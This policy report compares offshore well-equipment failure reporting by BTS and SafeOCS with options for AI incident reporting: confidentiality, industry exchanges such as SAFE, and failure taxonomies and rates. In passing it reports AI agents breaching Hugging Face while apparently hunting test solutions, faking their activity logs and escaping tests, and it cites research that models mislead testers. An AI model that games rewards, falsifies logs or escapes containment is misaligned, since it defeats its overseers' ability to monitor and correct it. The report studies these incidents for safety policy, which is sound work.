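BTS can check some of this against the weekly accounts that operators must also send BSEE of the work on each active well. It found 51 stack pulls between 2019 and 2023 that operators had not reported to SafeOCS, 44 per cent of the 115 it now counts for those years. Most of the unreported pulls were on rigs with surface preventers. Reporting seems to be better for subsea equipment, where since 2020 SafeOCS has received more reports of failures during operations than BTS can find in the weekly accounts.

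SafeOCS missed more than two fifths of the failures of one serious type, even though operators had a legal duty to report them and a promise of confidentiality. BTS found the missing cases only because operators had already described them to the regulator for another purpose.

Some operators also report far more than others. In 2017 four operators filed 81.8 per cent of the reports but drilled only 32.7 per cent of the new wells, according to SafeOCS. Two other operators did about the same amount of work between 2017 and 2023 but reported very different numbers of failures. BTS says their equipment, procedures or maintenance may have differed, or one may have underreported. The operator with the most reports could therefore be the most careful.

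Reports also do not always explain what went wrong. BTS expected a root cause analysis after every stack pull in 2017, but companies sent only 12 of the 18 failed components ashore for the maker or another specialist to examine. Of 119 reports about relief valves between 2017 and 2023, 108 included no further information from an investigation. Most of these valves were cheap, and operators simply replaced them.

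These figures can't show how much confidentiality helps, because BTS has never collected equipment reports without it. Operators do seem to care about secrecy. At an April 2025 meeting (transcript in SafeOCS, 2025), Michael Pittman of BSEE explained how to file the second copy that BSEE requires. He said most companies had been stamping their submissions "proprietary" in case someone requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. He also recommended entering reports directly into BSEE's system, because staff would scan a paper copy and email it internally, and a records request might cover that email.

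A steward for AI would have no weekly accounts to check reports against. A developer that reported no near misses might be running its agents safely, or it might not be looking for problems. To tell which, the steward would need to know how many agents the developer ran, for how long, and how closely it monitored them. It would also need some independent evidence of failures, such as the records of companies whose systems an agent had entered.

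### Reports that companies volunteer

The nine companies in the voluntary pilot were six operators, two drilling companies and one service company. BTS said in a filing for federal approval that all 100 entities regulated by BSEE could take part. The other 91 didn't necessarily refuse, since BTS had invited individual companies to help it design the system. Collia and Moreau say that CIPSEA and the signed agreements satisfied the participants' legal concerns. Confidentiality therefore seems to have worked for companies that were already interested.

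The nine companies supplied 8,631 events from 2014 to 2017. About 80 per cent had consequences, such as an injury, pollution or property damage. This is surprising for a programme that grew out of near-miss reporting. Safety specialists usually picture incidents as a triangle, with a few disasters at the top and many minor events and unsafe conditions at the bottom.

The pilot's design explains part of this, because it left out safety observations, such as a worker's note about an unsafe condition, which would have added to the bottom of the triangle. But the companies' own records may also have had few entries at that level. Collia and Moreau noticed that some of the property damage data matched the dollar threshold at which regulations require a report, and that records of smaller losses might not be consistent across companies. If companies mainly record what the law requires them to report,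 a voluntary system that collects their records will have the same gaps.

All the events in the pilot had also happened before BTS formed the planning team in January 2018. A company may find it easier to share a record from 2015 than to report last week's failure, which a regulator could still be investigating.

BTS doesn't appear to publish how many companies currently participate. The National Science Foundation's *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Reporting*, an entry in a catalogue of government data, lists 22,272 cases, so companies probably continued to send data after the pilot. The entry describes the collection as irregular. Approval for the programme's form expired in November 2021, and the government reinstated the programme in March 2023, according to OMB.report, a website that tracks federal forms. In 2024 SafeOCS staff were still encouraging companies to join. BTS's *Agency Information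 Collection Activities*, a notice open for comment until June 2026, proposes to renew the programme.

Scott Angelle, BSEE's director in July 2018, gave a more impressive figure. He told Safety+Health that BSEE had inherited "a program with a 3 percent participation rate" and raised it to 59 per cent. He didn't say what the percentages measured. They can't be the share of operators that reported equipment failures, which was 70 per cent in 2016 and 72 per cent in the first count for 2017. The 3 per cent doesn't match the pilot either, since its nine companies were 9 per cent of those eligible. Angelle may have weighted companies by size, for example by their share of offshore production, but that is a guess. His 59 per cent isn't good evidence that most companies had joined the voluntary programme.

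Evidence from other industries also suggests that a legal duty brings in more reports. In a CSET paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents, perhaps because organisations had little incentive to report them. They also cite the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which between 2016 and 2021 investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered companies to report such crashes, as well as crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, and by May 2023 it had recorded 522. Dixon and Frase think the order probably contributed to the increase. But it can't explain all of the difference, because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more of these vehicles were on the road by 2023.

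### Finding failures in the first place

A company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. In 2019, operators found 84.7 per cent of well control equipment failures during maintenance, inspection and testing, according to BTS (2024). They found the rest during drilling and other work on wells.

Operators find so many failures this way because rules and industry standards set out when to test equipment. Before a subsea blowout preventer goes into the water, the crew must operate every function from every control panel and test each barrier at a higher pressure than it is expected to face in the well. While the preventer is on the seabed, the crew opens and closes its rams and valves every seven days and normally pressure-tests them every 14 days. A leak that would be a nuisance before work on the well begins could be disastrous during a surge of oil and gas.

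AI developers have taken much longer to find or disclose some failures. SafeOCS's *WCE*, the dashboard for well control equipment, treats a report as on time if it arrives within 30 days of the event. TechRadar lists three AI cases that took longer:

- Anthropic did not detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there.
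- Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

Confidentiality could not have shortened the 72 days, because Anthropic didn't know it had anything to report. In the Australian case, OpenAI may have known about the breach for part of the 84 days, so a legal deadline or a safer way to report might have helped. Google may have suspected a breach some time before it confirmed one.

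Evidence can also be lost during delays like these because, as the TechRadar writer notes, organisations often delete their logs after 90 days. By the time Google confirmed the Gemini breach, the three companies might already have deleted the records they needed to work out what the model had done.

Testing an AI model is also harder than testing a valve, since a model can behave differently when someone is testing it. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They say researchers have no reliable way to minimise this problem. The agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their activity logs, so a developer that relied on those logs could miss or misunderstand an incident. Records that an agent cannot alter,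 such as those of the system it contacted, are more reliable evidence.

Developers can still find many failures by searching. According to Matias and Zhang, after the Hugging Face breach developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. At least some of these incidents had probably gone unreported because nobody had looked for them, and a promise of confidentiality would not have changed that. A rule requiring developers to search their records at set intervals might bring in more reports, as scheduled testing does offshore.

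### What developers disclosed without protection

In 2026 AI developers published many failures under their own names, although no law like CIPSEA protected them. In about half of the roughly 30 cases that TechRadar counted, the agent never reached an outside party, so the developer could probably have kept the failure secret. This is the best evidence that developers will sometimes report near misses without a promise of confidentiality.

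It matters whether they came forward freely or because someone else had already exposed the failure. The best-known cases differ:

| Case | Did someone outside expose it first? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July | OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own |
| False police tip | Apparently not | Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October |
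| Visa applications | Apparently not | Anthropic told the department on 8 October |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach |
| Gemini's breach of three companies | Unclear | Google confirmed it after about four months |

Only the Hugging Face disclosure clearly came after a victim had exposed the incident. But that case was public before most of the others, and it led other developers to look for similar failures. They also had reason to expect that journalists, officials or victims would find some of them anyway, and a company that discloses first can at least explain itself. Developers might disclose much less in a quieter year.

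The number of disclosures also depends on who receives them. If the counts in California's complaint are accurate and comparable, OpenAI told officials about far more incidents than it had made public. That would support the argument for a confidential channel. But the private count then appeared in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and other developers may conclude it is safer to tell officials less.

Developers already have one private channel. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement between its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists three subjects the agreement covers: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.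 An agent that breaks out of a test on its own might fall under the first or the third. The institute found it unclear how the agreement works in practice and how much members use it, so the agreement offers little evidence about whether confidentiality encourages rivals to share their failures.

The 2026 disclosures suggest that confidentiality matters least for dramatic incidents that outsiders may discover anyway. It could matter more for a near miss inside a developer's own systems, where the developer risks little by staying silent. Offshore companies also risk little by staying silent about near misses that they don't have to report, and only nine of them took part in the pilot.

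### Reports from people other than developers

Dixon and Frase don't think that any one way of collecting reports is enough. They propose a hybrid of three:

- Mandatory reporting would make organisations report certain kinds of incident, which should give more complete and consistent data.
- Voluntary reporting would cover incidents outside the legal definition. Dixon and Frase think that offering it might also reduce companies' resistance to the legal duty.
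- Citizen reporting would let the public, journalists and watchdog groups describe harms that they had experienced or discovered.

They expect the second and third to catch new kinds of failure, because developers train AI systems under controlled conditions that don't fully reflect how people will use them. But citizen reporting isn't enough on its own. In September 2023 the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to edit, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents. It relied on people submitting news stories, so it would not include a near miss that no journalist had heard about.

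SafeOCS and BSEE together already take all three kinds of report offshore. But Dixon and Frase want reports to go to an independent body partly for transparency and accountability, and BTS can't use its reports for those purposes.

For AI, outsiders may hold evidence that the developer lacks. The TechRadar writer points out that a developer can see which commands its agent sent, but only the business that received them can see their effects. He wants businesses that use agents to publish their own near misses.

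New York's RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. In an October 2026 memo on the Act, Matias and Zhang argue that these are poor measures of an agent's risk, which also depends on how independently it acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

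Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to another) that could change its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released one, the developer of the underlying model would have no logs of the attack and might not know about it. A law that required reports only from developers would miss the attack. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI.

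They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting. Their remedies include strong conflict-of-interest rules and systems that make reporting easier. BTS also tried to make reporting easier by accepting data in any format.

Under the offshore rules, the operator that uses a valve, rather than the manufacturer, must report failures, and it must also tell the manufacturer. AI laws mostly put the duty to report on the developer, the equivalent of the manufacturer. That makes sense when a model runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can see what it does. A company that runs another developer's open model is in the operator's position, and a similar rule would require it to report failures to both the steward and the developer.

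However, BSEE regulates only about 100 entities offshore, whereas Muse, a system for agents that Meta released in September 2026, quickly reached more than four million users. A law could require reports only from businesses whose agents can access other people's systems or data, and let everyone else report voluntarily.

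## Who could hold the reports and still warn people in time

Somebody has to hold AI reports, whether they come from developers, businesses that run their models or the public. BTS is good at keeping offshore reports secret, but it isn't set up to quickly warn other companies that face the same danger. Quick warnings may matter more in AI.

### How neutral BTS is

BTS can't punish the companies that report to it, belongs to a different department from BSEE, and has no commercial stake in offshore oil. Companies do have some say in how it runs the voluntary programme. After the pilot, BTS set up a steering committee of 9 to 12 people. According to Collia and Moreau, it includes BTS staff, independent specialists and people from companies that are actively submitting data. BTS leads the committee, whose members serve renewable three-year terms and advise on improving and promoting the programme.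 BTS's greatest strength is that CIPSEA legally requires it to keep the data confidential.

BTS has to bring in much of its technical skill. One of its specialists, Frank Adamek, checks the accuracy and consistency of the data that companies submit. According to SafeOCS, he has worked in oil and gas for more than 40 years and led a recovery effort at Macondo, the well that Deepwater Horizon was drilling. An AI steward would struggle to find someone similar, because many of the people who understand the latest models work for the developers, and their knowledge goes out of date much faster than an oil and gas specialist's knowledge of valves.

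Funding is BTS's weakest point, because SafeOCS depends on BSEE's sponsorship. CIPSEA prevents BTS from showing BSEE the reports, but it doesn't require BSEE to keep paying for the programme. If BSEE disliked the published totals or needed to save money, it could let the programme shrink. This kind of arrangement can last, since the FAA has paid for NASA's aviation reporting system for 50 years. An AI steward would still be safer if Congress funded it directly.

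### A federal statistical agency

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides which agencies count as statistical agencies under CIPSEA. In 2024 it recognised 16, including BTS, the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. None of them regulates AI, so any of them could assure developers that it cannot fine them, but none specialises in how AI systems fail.

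BTS itself could hold the reports. Its work for BSEE shows that a statistical agency can collect reports for a regulator in another department. It also runs a near-miss programme for shipping, and its *Precursor Safety Data Publications* lists a January 2026 report on using large language models to analyse maritime near misses. That experience could help BTS sort thousands of AI reports, but not work out why an agent had broken out of a test.

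The Census Bureau has an even older secrecy law. Title 13 of the U.S. Code protects both the census reports that companies send to the Bureau and the copies they keep. But it applies to information collected under that title, so the Bureau would probably need new authority to collect reports of AI near misses.

OMB could also recognise a new unit created for AI. But CIPSEA defines a statistical agency or unit as one whose activities are predominantly statistical, so a unit that mainly investigated incidents and issued warnings might not qualify.

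### NIST's AI centre

CAISI, the NIST centre named in the federal key practices, does not regulate developers or compete with them. NIST also writes technical standards, so it could use what it learns from one company's failure to write guidance for all developers.

But without a pledge like BTS's, developers would have less reason to trust it with a damaging report. NIST is also part of the Department of Commerce. Under Representative Moran's bill, the department would receive mandatory reports and could pass them to law enforcement. If the bill became law, developers would want a clear legal barrier between CAISSI and the rest of the department.

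Congress gave NIST a limited duty of secrecy in the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, under which NIST investigates building collapses. NIST must withhold safety information that people volunteer if the information isn't directly related to the collapse and NIST's director finds that releasing it would discourage others from coming forward. A similar law for AI would let CAISI keep a developer's name secret without limiting CAISI to statistics.

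This would leave CAISSI free to warn people. In slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes one-way incident reporting, in which companies tell an authority about an event afterwards, from incident response, in which information passes in several directions in real time. SafeOCS was designed for learning from reports after the event, so a steward that also had to issue urgent warnings would need different procedures and staff on call.

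### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Under the SAFE proposal, the AI industry would hold the reports itself. According to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, the exchange would collect reports confidentially, promptly tell those affected, and turn repeated failures into shared safeguards. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it.

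Its supporters argue that the industry can act faster than a public body. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says defenders must move "at agent speed" and can best do so together. The alliance grew from roughly two dozen members at its launch on 27 July to more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

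SAFE could also draw on expertise that BTS would have to hire. Its reviews would cover the model and its safeguards, the tools an agent uses, the software that runs the agent, and the people who monitor it. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other organisations to use. A developer could run such a test on its own systems the same day, but would learn from an industry total only that a problem was common.

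In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that existing channels don't fit. Security researchers usually report a software flaw so that its maker can issue a patch. When an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be nothing to patch. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it.

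Members would have to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios:

- an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised

Operators would also have to report certain near misses, even if they had believed the target was simulated. This would cover the Anthropic tests on machines that were mistakenly left online.

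The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data may have been exposed |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 30-day report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a cautious lawyer could delay it. Members would also have to preserve the prompts, the record of what the agent did, its tool calls, and the permissions and credentials it had.

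Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that SAFE was modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, and compared an agent's records to a flight recorder. But NASA's system relies on what pilots and others write about an event, while the National Transportation Safety Board examines flight recorders. SAFE would therefore combine confidential reporting like NASA's with some of the evidence collected in a crash investigation. This could help explain incidents better, but it also makes the file more useful to someone who wants to sue.

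TinyFish, an AI company, makes this objection in a commentary on the draft. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a plaintiff's lawyer could ask a court for the records a member had preserved for SAFE. That is good for victims, but companies may join reluctantly or not at all. Axios likewise found no formal safe harbour in the proposal. The alliance is relying on security companies' existing habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback".

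He was speaking for one of the companies that wrote the draft, and the companies with the most to disclose hadn't joined SAFE. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members. SAFE could still learn about some of their failures from victims such as Hugging Face, which is a member, but victims can't report a near miss that stayed inside a developer's systems.

The draft only partly answers Accascina's objection that SAFE lacks an independent public holder like NASA. It proposes neutral governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. That could stop NVIDIA, for example, from suppressing a finding about its own software, but many members would still sell AI products or compete with the companies that report. In his CircleID essay, Accascina proposes that international bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors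 AI incidents, help distribute lessons after SAFE has removed identities. These bodies would have no veto and no access to the confidential reports. This would help make the lessons public, but it wouldn't protect the original reports from competitors or courts.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers missing from SAFE already share information elsewhere. Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The companies share information with one another voluntarily.

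A fault in a test environment might count as one of the flaws the agreement covers, although the examples in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* are ways of attacking a model, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have shared information on all three of the agreement's subjects, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. This is the Forum's own account, but it is some evidence that competitors will share information about technical problems without a statistical agency between them. Jailbreaks may be easier to disclose than control failures, because the developer can blame an attacker.

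In a May 2026 brief on sharing and reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage voluntary sharing. It also describes developers voluntarily briefing government agencies on new capabilities or early test results, which would let officials hear about a danger before it caused an incident.

Some members have since begun working together more closely. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed this at a briefing in Washington. The largest developers can evidently cooperate without a new institution. But each can still decide what to tell the others, and companies outside the group may never hear what they share.

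The possible holders compare as follows:

| Holder | Power to punish | Commercial stake | Legal duty of secrecy | Technical skill | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS, offshore | None | None | CIPSEA and its own statute | Offshore specialists, partly brought in | Depends on BSEE |
| Statistical agency, for AI | None | None | CIPSEA | AI specialists to be hired | Depends on a sponsor or Congress |
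| CAISSI | None | None | No pledge comparable to CIPSEA | AI is its subject | Depends on the federal budget |
| SAFE | None | Many members sell AI products or security services | No statutory protection | Strong among members | Presumably members |
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Members are competitors | Agreement between companies | Strong among members | Industry |

### A fault in shared testing software

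Suppose a developer tests its agents in a closed environment built with commercial software. After a restart, the software connects the machine to the internet for a few seconds before blocking access again. During that time, an agent contacts an outside server but does no harm. Three rival developers use the same software. The first developer reports the near miss to a steward bound by CIPSEA.

The steward now knows that all three rivals are in danger. Without the reporter's consent, it may not tell them who filed the report or give details that would let them work it out. The software has only four customers, so if the steward said that "a user of this software" had an escape, each rival could rule itself out and would have only three candidates left. If it warned only the three rivals, they could ask each other and find out who hadn't received the warning. It would have to send the same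 message to all four customers or publish it. BTS has suggested hiding a source by aggregating reports, but here the steward has only one report.

The simplest solution is to ask the developer for consent. The steward can describe the fault exactly if the developer agrees, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids the disclosure. The rivals can then check their own logs for connections made during a restart. But the developer might refuse, especially if the owner of the outside server could sue, and even a willing developer might spend days consulting its lawyers.

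A steward could save time by asking for consent before anything goes wrong. Companies that voluntarily report near misses to SafeOCS sign an agreement with BTS before they send any data. A similar agreement for AI could let the steward warn others about faults in shared software within 24 hours, without naming the reporter. The agreement would have to describe the permitted warnings precisely, because CIPSEA requires informed consent and a general permission to share anything might not count.

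If the developer refuses, the steward can still recommend a precaution, because CIPSEA's secrecy doesn't cover recommended preventive actions. The steward could advise every developer to block internet access on the host computer, as well as in the testing software, before restarting a test. It wouldn't need to mention that anyone had reported a problem.

This works best when the advice applies to many companies. In the voluntary offshore pilot, BTS found that defects in platform grating had caused many falls. Because grating is common, BTS could recommend that companies inspect theirs without exposing anyone. In the software case, naming the product and urging users to act immediately would make people suspect that one of the four customers had suffered a failure. Vaguer advice would protect the reporter better, but the rivals might not realise that it was urgent or that it concerned them.

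For a report on subsurface safety valves, the SafeOCS team worked with manufacturers to group valves by design, so that people could compare makes and models with similar features. An AI steward could make a similar compromise by warning about any testing software that blocks internet access only after a restart, without naming the product. The three rivals would probably recognise the flaw, and so would users of other products that share it.

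The developer could also tell the software's maker directly. An AI reporting law could require this, as the offshore equipment rules do. The maker could then warn all its customers and fix the software without saying who had found the fault. But the maker might be slow to admit its product was defective, so the steward would still need a way to issue its own warning.

The industry schemes could move faster. If all four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the first could tell the other three the same day, but a smaller company using the same software might not hear about it. Under SAFE, the developer would have four business days to file its report if the case met the near-miss rules. Specialists could then publish a test for the fault. But the developer would have to trust an exchange run with its competitors to keep its name secret, without a law like CIPSEA to back that promise.

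### How long the lessons take

BTS publishes on more than one schedule. SafeOCS updates its dashboards on well control equipment and safety valves every month. Operators have 30 days to report a failure, so it could appear in the public figures about two months after they identify it. Near misses can take longer because companies in the voluntary programme submit data annually, according to OMB.report. A near miss in January might not reach BTS until the following year.

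Detailed analysis takes even longer. BTS published its report on 2023 valve failures in October 2024. In August 2026, the latest annual SafeOCS reports on its publications page were still those for 2023. That page lists only some recent publications, so a later report could have appeared elsewhere, but SafeOCS's news page had not announced one by May 2026. BTS did release the special report on subsurface valves in January 2026, which covered failures from 2017 to 2024.

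These delays may be tolerable offshore, where a valve can stay in a well for years, so a study of old failures still applies to equipment in use. AI models change faster. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. An annual report published ten months after the end of the year, as the valve report was, could describe models that had since had several successors. A reader in August 2026 who found only a report covering 2023 would be reading about the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

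Monthly dashboards would suit AI better than annual reports, but a month is still too long to leave three developers exposed to a known fault. An AI steward would need to send urgent warnings separately from its statistics and have an official available to approve them within hours. Slower studies would still be useful for the testing software, network controls and monitoring around the models, since developers may keep using these long after they replace a model.

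## How to classify failures that keep changing

A steward that publishes totals has to decide which failures to count together. AI models are replaced quickly, which makes this harder because a new model may fail in a way that nobody has named yet.

### A worn seal on the offshore form

A blowout preventer has rams, pairs of steel blocks that close across the well, with rubber seals called packers. Suppose a crew tests a subsea preventer before lowering it into the water, and one ram doesn't hold pressure. The crew opens it and finds worn packers. BTS's *A User Guide for Reporting Well Control Equipment Failure* (2017) uses this failure as an example. The operator's entries on the form might read:

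| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Subsea |
| Subunit | Blowout preventer stack |
| Item | Ram preventer |
| Component | Ram packer |
| Observed failure | Did not hold pressure |
| Detection method | Pressure test before deployment |
| Root cause | Wear and tear |

Each choice limits the next menu, so an operator who has chosen the ram sees only the ram's components and, after choosing a component, only the ways it can fail. The operator must name the smallest part that a crew can maintain. If a pressure regulator fails, the operator enters the regulator, not the control pod that contains it. Engineers at two companies should therefore describe the same worn packer the same way.

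Finding the cause takes more work. Specialists check whether the old packers lasted about as many closures as such packers usually do. The crew then fits new ones and tests the ram again. If the ram holds and the old packers lasted as long as expected, the cause is wear and tear; otherwise, something else went wrong.

The menu of causes also includes faulty design, manufacturing faults and maintenance errors. In one of the guide's examples, a flange leaked because workers had tightened its bolts to 380 newton-metres instead of the 380 foot-pounds (about 515 newton-metres) the procedure called for. If the preventer is still on the seabed and nobody can inspect it, the operator enters "assessment pending".

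### From failures to rates

A count of failures means little without a count of the equipment that could have failed. Suppose rigs have 600 packers of one design, which fail 12 times in a year, and 100 of another, which fail six times. The annual failure rates are 2 per cent and 6 per cent, so the second design is three times as likely to fail despite having fewer failures.

If nobody has counted all the valves in producing wells, the number of active wells can stand in. It is a rougher measure, because a well with four valves has more that can go wrong than a well with two.

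BTS divides failures of well control equipment by BOP days, so that a year with little drilling doesn't look safer than it was.

Operators also record how much use a part had before it failed. They count opening and closing cycles for valves and pistons, but running hours for pumps, because the two kinds of part wear out differently.

### Offshore categories change too

In January 2025 SafeOCS changed the detection categories on the well control form, so a later jump in one category might reflect only the new form. SafeOCS also added an outcome called "accelerated or early life failure", to separate unexpected failures from ordinary wear. A failure counts as early if it happens within three months for parts in general, one year for electronic and rubber-like parts, two years for metal parts, and five years for parts that nobody expects to fail. A packer that wore out after eight months would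 now count as an early failure. SafeOCS says it may revise these limits as data come in.

Some of SafeOCS's rules are arbitrary but useful. Hydraulic fluid can leak inside and outside a component at the same time, so two operators might classify the same leak differently. To prevent this, SafeOCS lists nine kinds of component, including shuttle valves and regulators, whose leaks always count as "control fluid leaks".

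The voluntary stream was harder to organise, because each company's database had its own fields. Collia and Moreau describe how BTS analysts used the codebook to sort each event in the pilot. The analysts decided whether the event had consequences, what kind of event it was, what the consequences were, where it happened and during what activity, and finally what caused it. For causes, they started with 15 "areas for improvement" from the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body. The companies and BTS added leadership, human factors and human performance, partly in response to the submitted data. It isn't obvious how an analyst would tell human factors from human performance.

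The pilot used rules to settle some borderline cases. For example, a crane's load swinging into a handrail counts as an equipment collision, but a crane dropping its load onto one does not.

More events fell under "normal/routine activities" than under any other activity, but the category had no standard definition. Some companies may have used it for crane work, which also had a separate category, mechanical lifting. If they did, the totals understated how many accidents happened during lifting. BTS could correct this only when the company's description mentioned a crane.

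An AI steward could therefore start work with imperfect categories, as BTS did. But BTS mostly had trouble labeling things that everyone already understood, such as cranes.

### What AI failures lack

A form could name some parts of an AI agent, such as the model, its tools and the test environment. But the model has no part that an engineer can take out and inspect like a packer. Turri (2026) points out in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that a system's behaviour depends heavily on its data and on where people use it. New data, retraining or even the response to an earlier incident can introduce a fault. Two reports that name the same model may therefore concern systems that behave differently.

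Causes are also harder to agree on, because it is difficult to tell from a model's behaviour why it acted that way. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, gives hallucinations and reward hacking as examples of malfunction. A reader can check a hallucination, which is a false statement. To call a failure reward hacking is partly to explain it, because the term means that the model pursued a high score and neglected the intended task.

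The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for test solutions. One analyst might attribute the break-in to reward hacking, another to a leaky test environment, and another to weak monitoring. All three could be right, but the offshore equipment form allows only one root cause.

A failure's category can depend on the developer's rules. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, argues that misuse becomes a security incident if the model's safeguards were supposed to block the request. The same dangerous answer could then be a security incident at one developer and misuse at another that has no such safeguard.

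AI failures can also be hard to reproduce. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on the workshop noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. An offshore crew can fit new packers and repeat the pressure test, but a developer that repeats a task may not see the failure again. If an agent escapes in 1 per cent of runs, a developer that runs the task 100 times has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no escape. It would need about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

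The more than 400 workshop participants also lacked a shared vocabulary and called for consistent terms and common report formats. In his slides, McGregor, whose organisation runs the AI Incident Database, rejected "accident" because it leaves out intended harm, "vulnerability" because it doesn't describe an event, and "crash" because it is too specific. He settled on "incident" but urged people to say which kind they mean. NIST plans to set up a group of interested organisations and update its guidance, but its road map has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. A steward that opened in 2027 would probably have to choose its own terms.

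### What to divide by

McGregor compares AI with cars. Self-driving cars can spread to more roads while becoming safer per mile. AI agents have no obvious equivalent of a mile, and each of the likely candidates has a weakness:

| Denominator | Best suited to | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (tasks started) | Faults that occur once per task, such as at start-up | A run may last a minute or a week |
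| Agent-hours | Faults that become likelier the longer an agent works | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Comparing the amount of text processed | A wordier model looks safer |
| Deployed users | Showing how many people could be affected | Ignores how much each person uses the agent, and leaves out internal tests |

The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. A hypothetical developer might record 20 failures in one quarter and 30 in the next. It starts the same number of runs in both quarters, but the average run grows from half an hour to two hours, and its agents use twice as many tokens per hour. Its failures therefore rise per run but fall per hour of running and per token.

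| Denominator | First quarter | Second quarter | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 | Rises from 2 to 3 per 10,000 |
| Agent-hours | 50,000 | 200,000 | Falls from 4 to 1.5 per 10,000 |
| Tokens | 5 billion | 40 billion | Falls from 4 to 0.75 per billion |
| Users | 200,000 | 300,000 | Stays at 10 per 100,000 |

The developer could truthfully report that failures per token had fallen by 81 per cent, even though an agent had become 50 per cent more likely to fail on any given task.

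On the offshore form, operators count cycles or hours depending on how a part wears out, which suggests a way to choose a denominator for AI failures. If testing software briefly opens an internet connection after every restart, the best denominator is the number of restarts. If an agent is more likely to look for a way around its limits the longer it is stuck, hours make more sense. A steward could collect several denominators from every developer and publish the same ones for each, so that no company could pick the one that suited it.

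The denominator of the failure rate needs counting rules, as the failures do, because an evaluation with 1,200 agents could count as one run or 1,200. The steward should count hours in sealed test environments separately from hours on the open internet, which are riskier for outsiders. A developer that monitored only a tenth of its agent-hours should report that fraction, because its failure rate would otherwise look too low.

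McGregor describes a less demanding method, which establishes only whether harm and exposure are each rising or falling. If failures fall while agents do more work by every measure, the failure rate must be falling too. The method is inconclusive when failures and most measures of use rise together, as in the invented developer's case.

### A few fixed fields and a written account

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that existing databases differ so much in structure and detail that they are hard to combine. One remedy is to keep a small set of fields fixed while everything else changes. An international standard along these lines is being drafted. Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, describes a working draft with 36 pieces of information, which its drafters want to keep compatible with an earlier OECD list of 29. They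 aim to finish in October 2027.

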